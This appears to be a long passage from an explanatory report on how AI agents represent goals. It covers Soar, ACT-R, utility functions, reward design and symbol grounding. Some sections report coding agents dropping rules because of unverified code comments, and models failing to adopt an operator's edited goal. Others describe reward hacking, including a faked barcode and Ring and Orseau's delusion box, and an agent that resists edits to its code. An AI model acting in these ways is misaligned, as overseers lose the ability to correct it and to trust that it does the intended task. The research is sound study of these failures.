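Menon and colleagues also came close to testing a human correction. After 15 steps of pursuing profit, they edited the system prompt to make the goal minimising emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, but the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually succeeded. They did not announce the edit, so a model might have missed it, and pressure from emails and news favoured the old goal. Even so, a classical planner would have switched, because it uses whatever goal is in the file each time it plans.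 A goal in a prompt is just as easy to edit, but the record of the agent's past actions can outweigh the edit.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents rules, such as a requirement to write passwords directly into source code, and placed comments in the code with arguments against them. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the password rule more and more often over 12 tasks, but rarely broke the opposite rule, which protected security. Many programmers would approve of this drift, but the agents had no proof that the comments came from anyone with authority. A person who can edit the code could therefore invent a security concern to make an agent abandon a legitimate instruction, as with the false cancellation in the parcel example. Comments in the code also led Grok Code Fast 1 to break a rule protecting privacy.

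One response is to maintain the commitment outside the language model. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) has a language model propose goals while ordinary code stores the plan and supplies its steps. In tests on one puzzle game, removing the store raised the abandonment score from 0, meaning the agent never abandoned its plan, to 1. This evidence is limited because the score compares the agent's actions with a plan that the agent without a store never saw, only two runs without the store produced a usable score, and no version of the agent completed a level.

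Researchers have also begun to test compliance with shutdown directly, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns any recorded run of an agent into such a test. Drift is harder to score, because an agent that changes its subgoals may be adapting sensibly. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), no standard criterion yet distinguishes drift from sensible adaptation. For a BDI agent, the commitment strategy provides a criterion. If the agent drops a goal without believing that any of the listed conditions holds, something has gone wrong.

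## What happens when an agent creates its own subgoals?

The BDI parcel robot got its subgoals from plans that people had written, such as the step `!go(room1)` in its delivery plan. Agents built in Soar also create subgoals that appear in no plan. They do this whenever they can't decide from their knowledge what to do next, and each subgoal lasts only until they can decide.

Soar is a *cognitive architecture*, a fixed set of memories and processes that people can use to build many different agents. Its development began in the early 1980s. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes robots, game characters and simulated pilots that run on it.

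### How Soar chooses what to do

A Soar agent keeps its current situation in *working memory* and its skills in a separate store of if-then rules. In STRIPS, one operator description held everything the planner knew about an action. Soar spreads this knowledge over separate rules that propose an operator, compare it with others and apply it. The agent repeats a cycle of five phases:

1. *Input.* New sensor data enters working memory.
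2. *Proposal.* All matching rules fire in parallel. Some draw inferences, some propose operators, and some create *preferences*, such as "A is better than B" or "reject C".
3. *Decision.* A fixed procedure uses the preferences to select one operator.
4. *Application.* Rules for the selected operator change working memory or create a motor command.
5. *Output.* Soar sends any commands to the motors.

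According to the Soar manual, a programmer can either store a description of the goal in working memory and write general rules that compare the situation with it, or build the goal into a rule. The manual's block-stacking program uses the second method, with one rule that recognises the finished tower and halts the program. Anyone who wants a different tower has to rewrite that rule. An architecture designed around goals can therefore run an agent that has no explicit goal in the sense used here.

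### Five ways to get stuck

Soar reaches an *impasse* when the preferences don't yield a choice or when it can't carry out the operator it has chosen. The manual lists four types of impasse and divides the last, no-change, into two subtypes.

| Impasse | Example for the parcel robot | What can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Rules propose two routes, and nothing distinguishes them. | A preference for one route, a preference against the other, or a rule that makes them indifferent |
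| Conflict | One rule prefers the door to the hall, and another prefers the hall to the door. | A preference that requires one route or rules one out |
| Constraint failure | One rule requires the hall, and another prohibits it. | Withdrawing one of the clashing preferences, since adding more can't help |
| State no-change | No rule proposes anything. | A new proposal |
| Operator no-change | The robot has selected Deliver, but no rule carries it out directly. | Smaller operators that carry it out, or a change that makes the robot select something else |

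When Soar reaches an impasse, it creates a *substate*, a separate workspace linked to the original state. Resolving the impasse is the subgoal. In the substate, the agent can propose and apply operators as usual, and if it gets stuck again, Soar adds another substate. The resulting stack looks like the planner's goal stack, but its subgoals come from gaps in the agent's knowledge rather than from unmet preconditions.

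Soar breaks large tasks into smaller ones through operator no-change impasses. Laird compares this with HTN planning, but points out that in Soar no stored structure fixes the decomposition in advance. In the substate for fetching an object, the agent might propose finding the object, going to it and picking it up, and it chooses among these during the task.

### Choosing between two routes

Suppose the robot is in room 1 holding the parcel, its destination is room 2, and the connecting door is open. One rule proposes Door, which goes straight through, and another proposes Hall, which goes round. No rule compares them, so Soar reports a tie. If a rule had marked them as indifferent, Soar would have picked one at random.

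The new substate contains a link to the original state, the type of impasse and, as the Soar tutorial explains, an entry for each tied operator. People wrote general rules for dealing with ties, but nobody wrote the specific goal "choose between Door and Hall". The rules propose one evaluation operator for each route. The first applies the robot's internal model of Door to a simulated copy of the situation, where the robot reaches room 2 in one move. The second does the same for Hall, which takes two moves. A comparison rule then creates the preference "Door is better than Hall".

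This preference is attached to the original state, so Soar treats it as the substate's *result*. The decision procedure runs again, selects Door and deletes the substate along with the imagined copies.

The subgoal also ends if its reason disappears. If a colleague shuts the connecting door while the robot is still comparing routes, the rule that proposed Door no longer matches, only Hall remains, and the robot takes it. A relativized goal in Cohen and Levesque's logic ends in a similar way, but a designer has to state its reason, whereas Soar derives the reason from the impasse.

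Earlier versions of Soar did this less reliably. In the manual's example, an exploration robot decides in a substate to travel somewhere distant, partly because it has enough power. If the power then fails and no rule updates that substate, the robot continues as before. Soar now records which outside facts a substate's lasting conclusions depend on, and deletes the whole substate if any of those facts changes. According to the manual, analysis suggested that this takes less computation than finding the particular conclusion that has become wrong.

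### After learning, the subgoal disappears

When a substate produces a result, Soar can learn a rule from it, a process called *chunking*. It traces back through the rules that fired in the substate and collects the facts from outside that they tested. These facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. Soar also replaces particular objects with variables where it can. For the two routes, the new rule (a *chunk*) is roughly:

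> IF the robot is in room x, its destination is room y, an open door joins x and y, and rules have proposed both Door and Hall,
> THEN Door is better than Hall.

The next time the robot faces this choice, between these rooms or any others with a connecting door, the chunk fires during the proposal phase, so there is no tie, substate or comparison. Laird reports that the gains in performance are much greater than the overhead of the analysis.

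The first time, the robot's trace shows that it considered two routes and chose the one with fewer moves. The second time, the trace shows only that it selected Door. The robot's behaviour still serves the subgoal of finding the shorter route, but that subgoal no longer exists anywhere while the robot runs. Unlike the weights of a neural network, the chunk is readable, so a person can see from its conditions when the robot will prefer the door, but the conditions don't include the reason for that preference.

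The chunk also affects later edits to the rules. Suppose a vase now stands in the doorway, and someone rewrites the comparison rule so that passing a vase counts as ten extra moves. The robot will keep using the door, because the comparison rule fires only in a tie and the chunk prevents the tie.

The outcome depends on where the programmer put the criterion. If working memory had contained an entry such as "minimise: moves" and the comparison rule had tested it, chunking would have made that entry a condition of the chunk. Changing the entry to "minimise: damage" would then stop the chunk from matching, and the robot would deliberate again. If the criterion is built into the comparison rule, the chunk has no such condition and would still match after the criterion changed. Explicit storage therefore matters more in an agent that learns, because it determines whether the agent stops applying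 old chunks when its criterion changes.

A person can also override the chunk by adding a rule that prohibits Door when a vase is in the way. Soar removes prohibited operators before it compares the rest, so the rule takes precedence over the learned preference. Laird describes a similar arrangement for reinforcement learning in Soar, which adjusts numerical preferences according to reward. Soar uses these numbers only when the other preferences leave the choice open, so a hand-written rule against collisions applies from the start. Soar doesn't use chunking for decisions that rest on these numbers, because the same situation might lead to a different decision next time.

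### Simulated pilots at full scale

The best-known large Soar system is TacAir-Soar, which flew military aircraft in simulations. It had more than 5,000 rules and could carry out most US missions for fixed-wing military aircraft. Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999), in *Automated intelligent pilots for combat flight simulation*, report that it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in a 1997 training exercise for 48 hours without a break. It was also running at a naval air station in Virginia and an Air Force laboratory in Arizona.

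Human operators could give a simulated pilot new orders in flight without stopping the program or restarting the mission. Soar suits this well because a new order changes working memory, and any proposal that depended on the old order is withdrawn at the next opportunity. The exercise is good evidence that an agent with a hierarchy of explicit goals can run for days at scale and still take instructions. But the pilots had an easier job than a robot would, since the simulator supplied the locations of objects.

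### ACT-R and the value of a goal

ACT-R, the other long-lived cognitive architecture, is mainly a theory of the human mind. In *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, Anderson, Bothell and colleagues divide the mind into modules for vision, movement, memory and goals. Each module has a *buffer* that holds a single unit of information, and the rest of the system can respond only to what is in the buffers. The *goal buffer* tracks where the person is in solving a problem. In contrast, Soar's working memory can hold any number of elements, as long as each is connected to a state, according to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022).

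ACT-R also fires only one rule, or *production*, in each cycle of about 50 milliseconds. If several match, it compares their utilities. In the version from the early 2000s, the utility of production $i$ is

$$U_i = P_i G - C_i$$

where $P_i$ is the estimated probability of achieving the current goal if this production fires, $G$ is the value of the goal, and $C_i$ is the expected cost, usually in seconds. Suppose going through the door takes 4 seconds and has worked nine times out of ten, while the hall takes 8 seconds and always works. If the goal is worth 20, the door scores 14 and the hall 12. If it is worth 60, the door scores 50 and the hall 52, so a more valuable goal makes the agent choose more cautiously. ACT-R adds random noise, so the higher score usually wins but not always.

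### Do people keep a stack of goals?

Earlier versions of ACT-R stored pending goals in a stack that never lost a goal and always returned the newest first. Psychologists used the Tower of Hanoi to test whether human memory works this way. In this puzzle, people move disks of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, a person first has to move the others out of the way, so the puzzle produces a long chain of suspended goals.

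John Anderson and Scott Douglass (2001) gave people problems that took 15 moves. *Interruption of the Tower of London Task* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006) reports that people were slower at points where they had to recall a goal, and slower still if they had formed it longer ago. They were also more likely to have forgotten older goals. Anderson and Douglass reproduced the data with a model that treated goals as ordinary memories, and concluded that ACT-R didn't need a separate stack for goals.

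Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, went further and had goals compete. In their model, the most active goal controls behaviour. A goal's activation is

$$m = \ln\frac{n}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $n$ is how many times the person has brought the goal to mind and $T$ is its age in seconds. Someone who rehearses a goal ten times in its first second gives it an activation of 2.3. If she then turns to something else for eight seconds, it falls to 1.2, and a new goal with 2.3 takes over. To return to the old one she needs a cue, which adds activation. In the puzzle, the disks themselves can serve as cues, because moving one disk uncovers the next that needs attention.

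Altmann and Trafton fitted a simulation to the times people took between moves in an earlier experiment. It accounted for 99% of the variance on four-disk problems and 95% on five-disk problems. When they disabled its memory for goals, the five-disk figure fell to 52%. A stack-based model fitted the times equally well, so the times alone couldn't distinguish the theories. They then held the simulation's settings constant and used it to predict the total number of moves people would make.

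| Average number of moves | Four disks | Five disks |
|---|---|---|
| Stack-based model (always the minimum) | 15 | 31 |
| Model with decaying goals | 17.7 | 50.6 |
| People | 19.2 | 53.5 |

The stack-based model makes no errors. The decaying-goals model sometimes retrieves the wrong goal and leaves the shortest path, as people do. This is strong evidence against a perfect stack, though it covers only two sizes of puzzle, and the experimenters had guided people towards the strategy the simulation used.

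Interruptions provide a separate test. In experiments by Hodgetts and Jones, a mood questionnaire appeared halfway through a similar puzzle. People took longer to make their next move afterwards, especially if the interruption was longer or more complex, whereas a perfect stack would have let them resume at once. *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* (2006), which reports a second set of experiments by the same researchers, found that people resumed faster if they had a moment to study the puzzle before the interruption, and more slowly if its visual cues had changed afterwards. Altmann and Trafton's model predicts both effects, whereas Anderson and Douglass had largely discounted preparation before an interruption.

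These results are evidence against the stack as a model of human psychology, but not against its use in engineering. Altmann and Trafton attribute its popularity to early researchers who used it to simplify their programs, which readers then mistook for a claim about the mind. An agent meant to predict human mistakes has to be able to lose its goals. A stack works better for an agent that delivers parcels, and it also lets a person see exactly which goals are pending.

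### Asking a language model at an impasse

Several groups are trying to combine Soar, which tracks its subgoals reliably but is limited to the knowledge in its rules, with language models, which have broad knowledge but are less reliable at keeping to a goal. An impasse is a convenient place to join them because it already defines a specific question. Soar records the type of failure and opens a local decision process to deal with it, as *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) explains.

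*CogRec* (2025) describes a recommendation system that works this way. When Soar's rules can't settle a decision, the system sends the details of the impasse to a language model, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. The system should therefore need the model less as it gains experience, and people can read the rules it has learned.

But chunking was designed for reasoning that Soar can trace. If the parcel robot asks a language model which route to take and mentions the open door, the vase and the time of day, Soar can record what was in the question but not which facts affected the answer. A chunk that includes all three facts may never match again, while one that leaves out the vase may send the robot past it. The model might also answer differently if asked again, but the chunk would make the first answer permanent. Laird requires decisions in a substate to be deterministic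 to prevent this.

One safeguard is to check a language model's answers before using them. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a design in which a Soar agent controls the robot, queries a language model and tests each response against what it knows about the current situation. The team had previously built agents that gathered knowledge from language models, but had done little to connect a language model to this agent.

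Other projects use language models to write the rules in advance. *NL2GenSym* (2025) generates Soar rules from ordinary language, with a water-jug measuring puzzle as its case study. *NL2CA* (2025) turns people's descriptions of their experience into formal logic and then into production rules, and its developers tried these rules in simulated driving. In both projects, a person can read the rules before the agent uses them, as with the HTN methods that Xu and Muñoz-Avila's planner learned.

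Knowledge can also move in the opposite direction. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes work by Wu and colleagues, who gave records of ACT-R's decision-making to the language model Llama-2 13B and trained a classifier to predict ACT-R's expert decisions from the model's internal activity. They then studied whether further training could transfer ACT-R's knowledge into the model. The transferred knowledge would be stored in the model's weights, where a person could no longer find and edit the rule behind a decision.

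## Does an agent with a written utility function do what the function says?

ACT-R uses utilities to choose between rules that serve a single goal. In a utility-based agent, the utility function is the goal, and the agent picks the action it expects to score highest. Its behaviour can differ from what a reader of the function would predict and from what the function's author wanted. The agent's probabilities may be wrong, its search may stop too early, or it may find a way to raise its score without doing the intended task. The function may also misrepresent what people want.

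### A fast route and a safe one

Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (2013), in *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, write the expected utility of a strategy $s$ as

$$\mathrm{EU}(s \mid h) = \sum_o P(o \mid h, s)\, U(o)$$

where $h$ is what the agent already knows and $o$ ranges over the possible outcomes. The agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results.

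The parcel robot's function gives 100 for a delivery, −1 for each minute and −50 for damage. If the chance of damage on the short, 4-minute route is $p$, that route is worth $96 - 50p$, while the long, safe route is worth 92. The robot therefore switches to the long route when $p$ rises above 8%.

The 8% figure follows from the numbers in the utility function, although nobody wrote it down. Those numbers also treat one damaged parcel as being as bad as 50 minutes of delay. An operator who disagrees with that trade-off can spot the mistake before the robot moves.

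### Asking people for their utilities

Decision analysts have a standard method for obtaining such numbers, which von Neumann and Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Suppose the operator prefers a parcel that arrives on time to a late one, and a late one to one that the robot destroys. The analyst gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. In a *standard gamble*, the operator then chooses between a late parcel for certain and a gamble in which the parcel arrives on time with probability $\pi$ and is otherwise destroyed. If she has no preference between the two when $\pi$ is 0.9, the late parcel has a utility of 0.9.

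Health researchers also use the *time trade-off*. In an example from *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, someone values 10 years with frequent headaches as much as 7 years in good health, so their utility for life with headaches is 0.7.

The ends of a utility scale are arbitrary. Doubling every utility, or adding 10 to all of them, doesn't change any of the agent's decisions, so a reader can interpret a utility of 0.9 only by comparing it with the other values.

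Chajewska and colleagues needed utilities for a program that advised pregnant women on prenatal tests. Such programs often use an *influence diagram*, a graph with separate nodes for uncertain events, decisions and utility. Only the utilities differed between users; the probabilities stayed the same. Even a simplified version, with one disease and two tests, had 22 outcomes. Scoring each feature of an outcome separately and adding the scores would have been unreliable. For instance, a woman who has had a miscarriage will usually want to be able to conceive again, but the researchers couldn't assume this of a woman who hasn't had one. They therefore sorted previously collected utility functions into groups and used a few easier yes/no questions to place each new patient in one. The program then advised her using an earlier patient's function.

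For longer tasks, designers often use a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state, a reward for each state or step, and a time limit. The utility of a course of events is the sum of its rewards. A planner can use the reward function while it runs, which makes the function an explicit goal, or engineers can use the function only to train a policy. Much of the evidence about badly written functions comes from training, but the same mistakes would affect a planner that used those functions.

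People often give inconsistent answers to the questions used to elicit their utilities. In *Estimation of utility weights for major liver diseases according to disease severity*, a Korean survey, 125 of 407 participants gave inconsistent standard-gamble answers. In *QALYs without bias?*, 29 of 97 people rated some health state below another that was no better in any respect. *The time horizon matters* (Matza, Boye and colleagues, 2015) found that people tended to give lower utilities when a question referred to their own remaining life expectancy instead of a fixed 10 years. *Lottery Equivalents* points out that the usual methods build each question on earlier answers, so one biased answer can distort the rest. Two competent analysts could therefore give an agent different utility functions for the same person.

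*Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization* (2012) says it is practically impossible for people to state an exact probability with confidence. It prefers questions such as "Would you take the gamble at 0.8?", which narrow the range of possible utilities but don't give an exact value.

### Wrong odds and short searches

Suppose the operator does value an undamaged parcel at 50 minutes, but the robot believes that the short route has a 5% chance of damage when the true figure is 15%. The robot takes the short route because it expects a utility of 93.5, compared with 92 for the long route. The short route actually gives 88.5 on average. The robot damages too many parcels because its probability estimate is wrong, even though its utility function and arithmetic are correct.

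An operator who notices the damage might raise the penalty to 100. The robot then takes the long route, but for the wrong reason, and it will be too cautious wherever its damage estimates were accurate.

A planner with the right probabilities can still choose the worse route if its search is too short. With a penalty of 100 and a true risk of 5%, the long route scores 92 and the short one 91. If the planner looks only five minutes ahead, it leaves out the delivery at the end of the long route, so it scores that route at −5 and takes the short one. Looking further ahead takes more computation, and the Tileworld experiments showed that even a small grid can have too many states for an exact solution.

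### Why the best-looking option disappoints

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated utility can overestimate what it will get, even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose the robot has three routes, each worth exactly 90, and the errors in its estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4. The highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high, so on average the robot expects 93.4 and gets 90. With 30 routes, the gap grows to about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, and the robot would expect about 98.

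James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. It weakens when some options really are better than others, though more slowly than they first thought. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed an error in their simulation. If the three routes are worth 86, 90 and 94, the robot picks the best one 73% of the time. Its average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations (about 2.2 points), not the 0.22 given in the original paper.

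They correct each estimate by combining it with prior knowledge using Bayes' rule. Suppose routes in this building are usually worth about 85, with a standard deviation of 4. A new route has an estimate of 94 with an error of 4, and a familiar one has an estimate of 92 with an error of 1. The corrected values are 89.5 and 91.6, so the robot should take the familiar route. The correction depends on having a good prior, and one reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. If the prior and the size of the error are the same for every option, the correction lowers the robot's expectations without changing its choice.

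The same selection picks out mistakes in the utility function. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a flawed reward as

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

where $q$ is what people actually want, $s$ is something irrelevant that also earns reward, and $\alpha$ is how well the reward matches people's wishes. The harder a system searches for high $r$, the more it may end up with options that are high in $s$. A better search therefore corrects the robot that looked only five minutes ahead, but it can make a robot with a badly written function worse.

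### An agent that can set its own score

Suppose the robot computes its utility from a barcode scanner in room 2. If it can print barcodes, it could hold a copy of the parcel's barcode up to the scanner and leave the parcel in room 1. It would still be maximising its function exactly as written, since the function refers to the scanner's reading.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study the general case with an imaginary *delusion box*, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. They consider four idealised agents with unlimited computing power:

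- A reinforcement-learning agent sets its reward to the maximum. If $\bar{r}$ is the average reward it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it uses the box at the latest once its probability that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar{r})$. For an expected reward of 0.5, that is two thirds.
- A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is a condition on its observations, feeds itself the shortest sequence that satisfies it.
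- An agent that tries to predict its observations makes them predictable.
- An agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because observations it has written itself teach it nothing about the world outside.

The fourth result doesn't help someone who wants an agent to deliver parcels. Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can alter the agent's code. In a simple version of this case, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves just like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because losing the code would end its maximum rewards. This gives a utility maximiser another reason to resist edits.

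One reply is to define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. The robot would then predict that copying the barcode leaves the parcel in room 1, so it would have no reason to use the trick. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this approach and accepts that the model must be accurate. An agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair, but the essay points out that an inaccurate model would cause such failures anyway.

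### Auditing reward functions for self-driving cars

Designers can also make ordinary mistakes when they write the function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) measured how often this happens. It reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, using eight checks, and studied 10 of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to their authors.

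| Check | Finding or example |
|---|---|
| Does the function reward a style of driving instead of an outcome? | Yes in at least 13 of 19 papers, for example by penalising lane changes |
| Does it rank two drives differently from people? | In 7 of the 9 papers where this was possible to calculate, a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores higher than staying parked |
| Does it allow too much risk? | None of the 9 demands safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old |
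| Does it contain a loophole that a car can learn? | No catastrophic ones, but one racing car always tried to stay in the middle of the track |
| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | A function without passenger comfort may lead to harsh acceleration |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both cover damage to the car |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes in all 8 papers whose authors described the process |
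| Is the description of the problem incomplete? | Yes in 9 of 10 papers |

The third check uses the same logic as a standard gamble. Staying parked is the certain option, and driving is a gamble between arriving and crashing. The probability of arrival $p$ at which the two are equal satisfies

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrive}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

where $G$ is the total reward for a trip.

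Suppose a function gives 100 for completing a 10-kilometre trip, 50 for getting halfway and 0 for staying parked. If the crash penalty is below 50, a certain crash at the halfway point scores higher than staying parked. With a penalty of 200, that crash scores −150, and the break-even probability of completing the trip, $p$, is 0.6. That is 1.5 completed trips for every crash, or one crash every 20 kilometres. To require 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to raise the penalty to 1,000,000. Someone who saw a penalty of 200 for a collision and a reward of 100 for arrival might reasonably have thought the function put safety first.

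Even under the most cautious function in the audit, a car would score better by driving than by staying parked if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that drunk teenagers do. These figures are the crash rates the functions allow, and the trained cars may have driven better. One of the nine papers was about a racing game, where road-safety standards don't apply.

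One argument for low penalties is that a learner that crashes constantly at first may learn from a realistic penalty never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or gradually raising the penalty to its true value during training. Either way, the designers would have to write down the true value. None of the eight papers that mixed in rewards for driving style had kept that value separate.

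*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from these manual checks, which it described as hard to apply to a domain as complex as driving.

### Treating the function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its written function as evidence about what the designer wants. A designer usually writes a function that works in the situations they have in mind, so the agent can trust it in similar situations but should be unsure about it elsewhere.

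Suppose the parcel robot's designer tested it only on dry floors and gave wet floors a weight of 0. A weight of −100 would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so the robot can't tell which one she would want. Formally, the method assumes that

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ are the weights she wrote, $w^*$ the weights she really wants, and $\tilde{M}$ the environment she had in mind. The expectation is over the paths $\xi$ that the robot would take in $\tilde{M}$ if it followed $\tilde{w}$, and $\phi(\xi)$ counts the features of a path, such as metres of wet floor. The robot assumes that she is more likely to write weights that lead to behaviour she would like in that environment. A higher $\beta$ means that it assumes a more skilled designer. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer a range of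 plausible values for $w^*$ from the weights she wrote, then plans for the worst of them, so it goes round the puddle.

The researchers tested inverse reward design on grid maps called Lavaland. The designer's map had only dirt, grass and a target, but 5% of the test map was lava, which her function didn't penalise. A robot that took the function literally could drive through the lava, whereas one that used inverse reward design reliably avoided it in the simple versions. It avoided lava even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

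The robot would also avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The method assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features and that designers' errors follow a simple random pattern. The driving audit is evidence against the second assumption, since most of the papers made the same kinds of mistake. The method also has to solve a planning problem as part of its reasoning, which is slow in large environments.

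In a follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate function for each of several environments, and an algorithm infers a common function from them. This gives the robot more evidence, but only about environments that somebody thought to include. Inverse reward design also deliberately makes the written function a poorer guide to behaviour. A person who reads a weight of 0 for wet floors would expect the robot to drive through the puddle, but the robot may avoid it.

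### When a language model writes the function

Designers can now have a language model write the reward function as code, train a policy on it and revise it in a loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots. Two of its authors also watched recordings of the results. On tasks that required a humanoid robot to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two raters judged the movement unnatural in all nine. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much, so the benchmark's reward was at fault as well as the training. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a simulated patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of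 300 kilograms.

*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) counted failures in generated reward functions on 20 tasks for robot hands. Of the functions generated by Eureka, a well-known method, 10.4% gave high reward to policies that failed the task, and another 21.2% gave no useful signal for learning. The figures for a second method were 4.7% and 12.6%.

A more detailed description doesn't reliably solve the problem. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, gave a language model very precise descriptions of known reward functions and had it write its own versions. They compared how each original and the model's version ranked 500 simulated runs, with 1 meaning identical rankings and 0 meaning no relation. For motorway traffic, the model's version scored 1.00 when the original rewarded only average speed, but 0.17 when the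 original traded speed against safe distances.

Their alternative resembles utility elicitation. Language models choose a few measurable features, a program invents pairs of outcomes using those features, and someone picks the better outcome in each pair. The program then fits weights to the answers. When a language model made the choices from the same precise description, the score rose from 0.21 to 0.84 for a function that put patients' health first in giving insulin. For the trade-off between speed and distance, the score was still only 0.20. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues haven't yet tested the method with human answers, and some of the invented outcomes may be physically impossible, which could make them hard for people to compare.

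### What a person can learn from the numbers

The exchange rates between outcomes are the most useful thing to read in a utility function. Knox and colleagues calculated acceptable crash rates without a car or a trained policy, and an operator can likewise calculate how many minutes of delay are equivalent to one damaged parcel. A common unit makes such comparisons easier, and they suggest expressing every outcome of driving in money, as governments already do for some risks. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. A collision penalty of 200 points is easier to overlook than a dollar figure like this, which a designer would have to defend.

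The exchange rates show which outcome the agent should prefer, but whether it acts accordingly also depends on its model and its search. Watching the agent may not reveal which part is at fault. In *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, an agent learns to cross a grid with pits. When the reward for entering a pit was +5, the best policy was to avoid the pit, but the agent went in because it hadn't learned well enough. When the reward was +20, the agent went in again, but this was now the best policy, as it is for any pit reward above about 7.8. *Q-Learning Lab* at first attributed the +5 case to a badly written reward too, but the grid was small enough to compute the best policy for each function and so tell the cases apart. Nobody can do that calculation exactly for a car in traffic, so an engineer who sees it drive badly has to test the function, the model and the search separately.

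## Do the goal's symbols refer to what people think they do?

An engineer who tests the function, the model and the search separately still reads all three through names that a programmer chose. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned that such names prove nothing. He criticized researchers who label a data structure GOAL or a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, a complaint that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) repeats. A researcher who does this is "merely begging the question", McDermott wrote, and misleads himself most of all. McDermott suggested that the researcher call the loop G0034 instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it understands something. An article in Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, lists this kind of naming as one of the three mistakes that McDermott's paper concentrates on.

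The same test can be applied to the parcel robot's goal. If we replace At with G0034, parcel with G0035 and room2 with G0036, in the goal and in every operator, the goal becomes G0034(G0035, G0036). The planner still finds the same plan, because it only checks whether symbols match. A patient reader could still work out from the operators that an object can't be G0034 anywhere while the robot is doing G0037 to it, but nothing in the file shows that G0036 is a room. If anything makes G0036 refer to a room, it is the code that connects the symbol to cameras and motors, so a person who wants to know what the goal means has to inspect that code too. The words "belief" and "intention" in a BDI program should be tested the same way.

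### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the meaning of a program's symbols could belong to the program and not just to the people who read them. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to more entries, so the learner never connects a word to the thing it refers to, such as a horse. Adding all of Chinese literature wouldn't help. The renamed planning file has the same problem, since its operators relate G0034 to G0037 but relate neither to a parcel.

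The standard reply was that symbols get their meaning when somebody connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad answered that picking out objects in sensor data is most of the problem, and proposed a hybrid system. A neural network learns which features distinguish horses from everything else, and "horse" becomes the name for whatever has them. Another detector does the same for "stripes". The program can then define "zebra" as "horse and stripes" and recognise its first zebra. The new symbol gets its connection to the world from the old ones, and presumably their mistakes too, so the program would label a horse in a striped blanket a zebra.

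People still disagree about whether this solves the problem, or whether there was a problem at all. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was attacking only symbolic AI and thought the difficulty could be solved, unlike the philosopher John Searle in his Chinese Room argument. The roboticist Luc Steels wrote a paper titled "The symbol grounding problem has been solved". According to *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), Steels meant "to some extent", and he set a new challenge, which was to get machines to build networks of meaning on their own. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls the problem ill-posed because it adopts the symbolists' idea of a symbol. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015), by contrast, holds that no proposal, including hybrids, really explains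 how a machine's symbols could be about something without a human interpreter.

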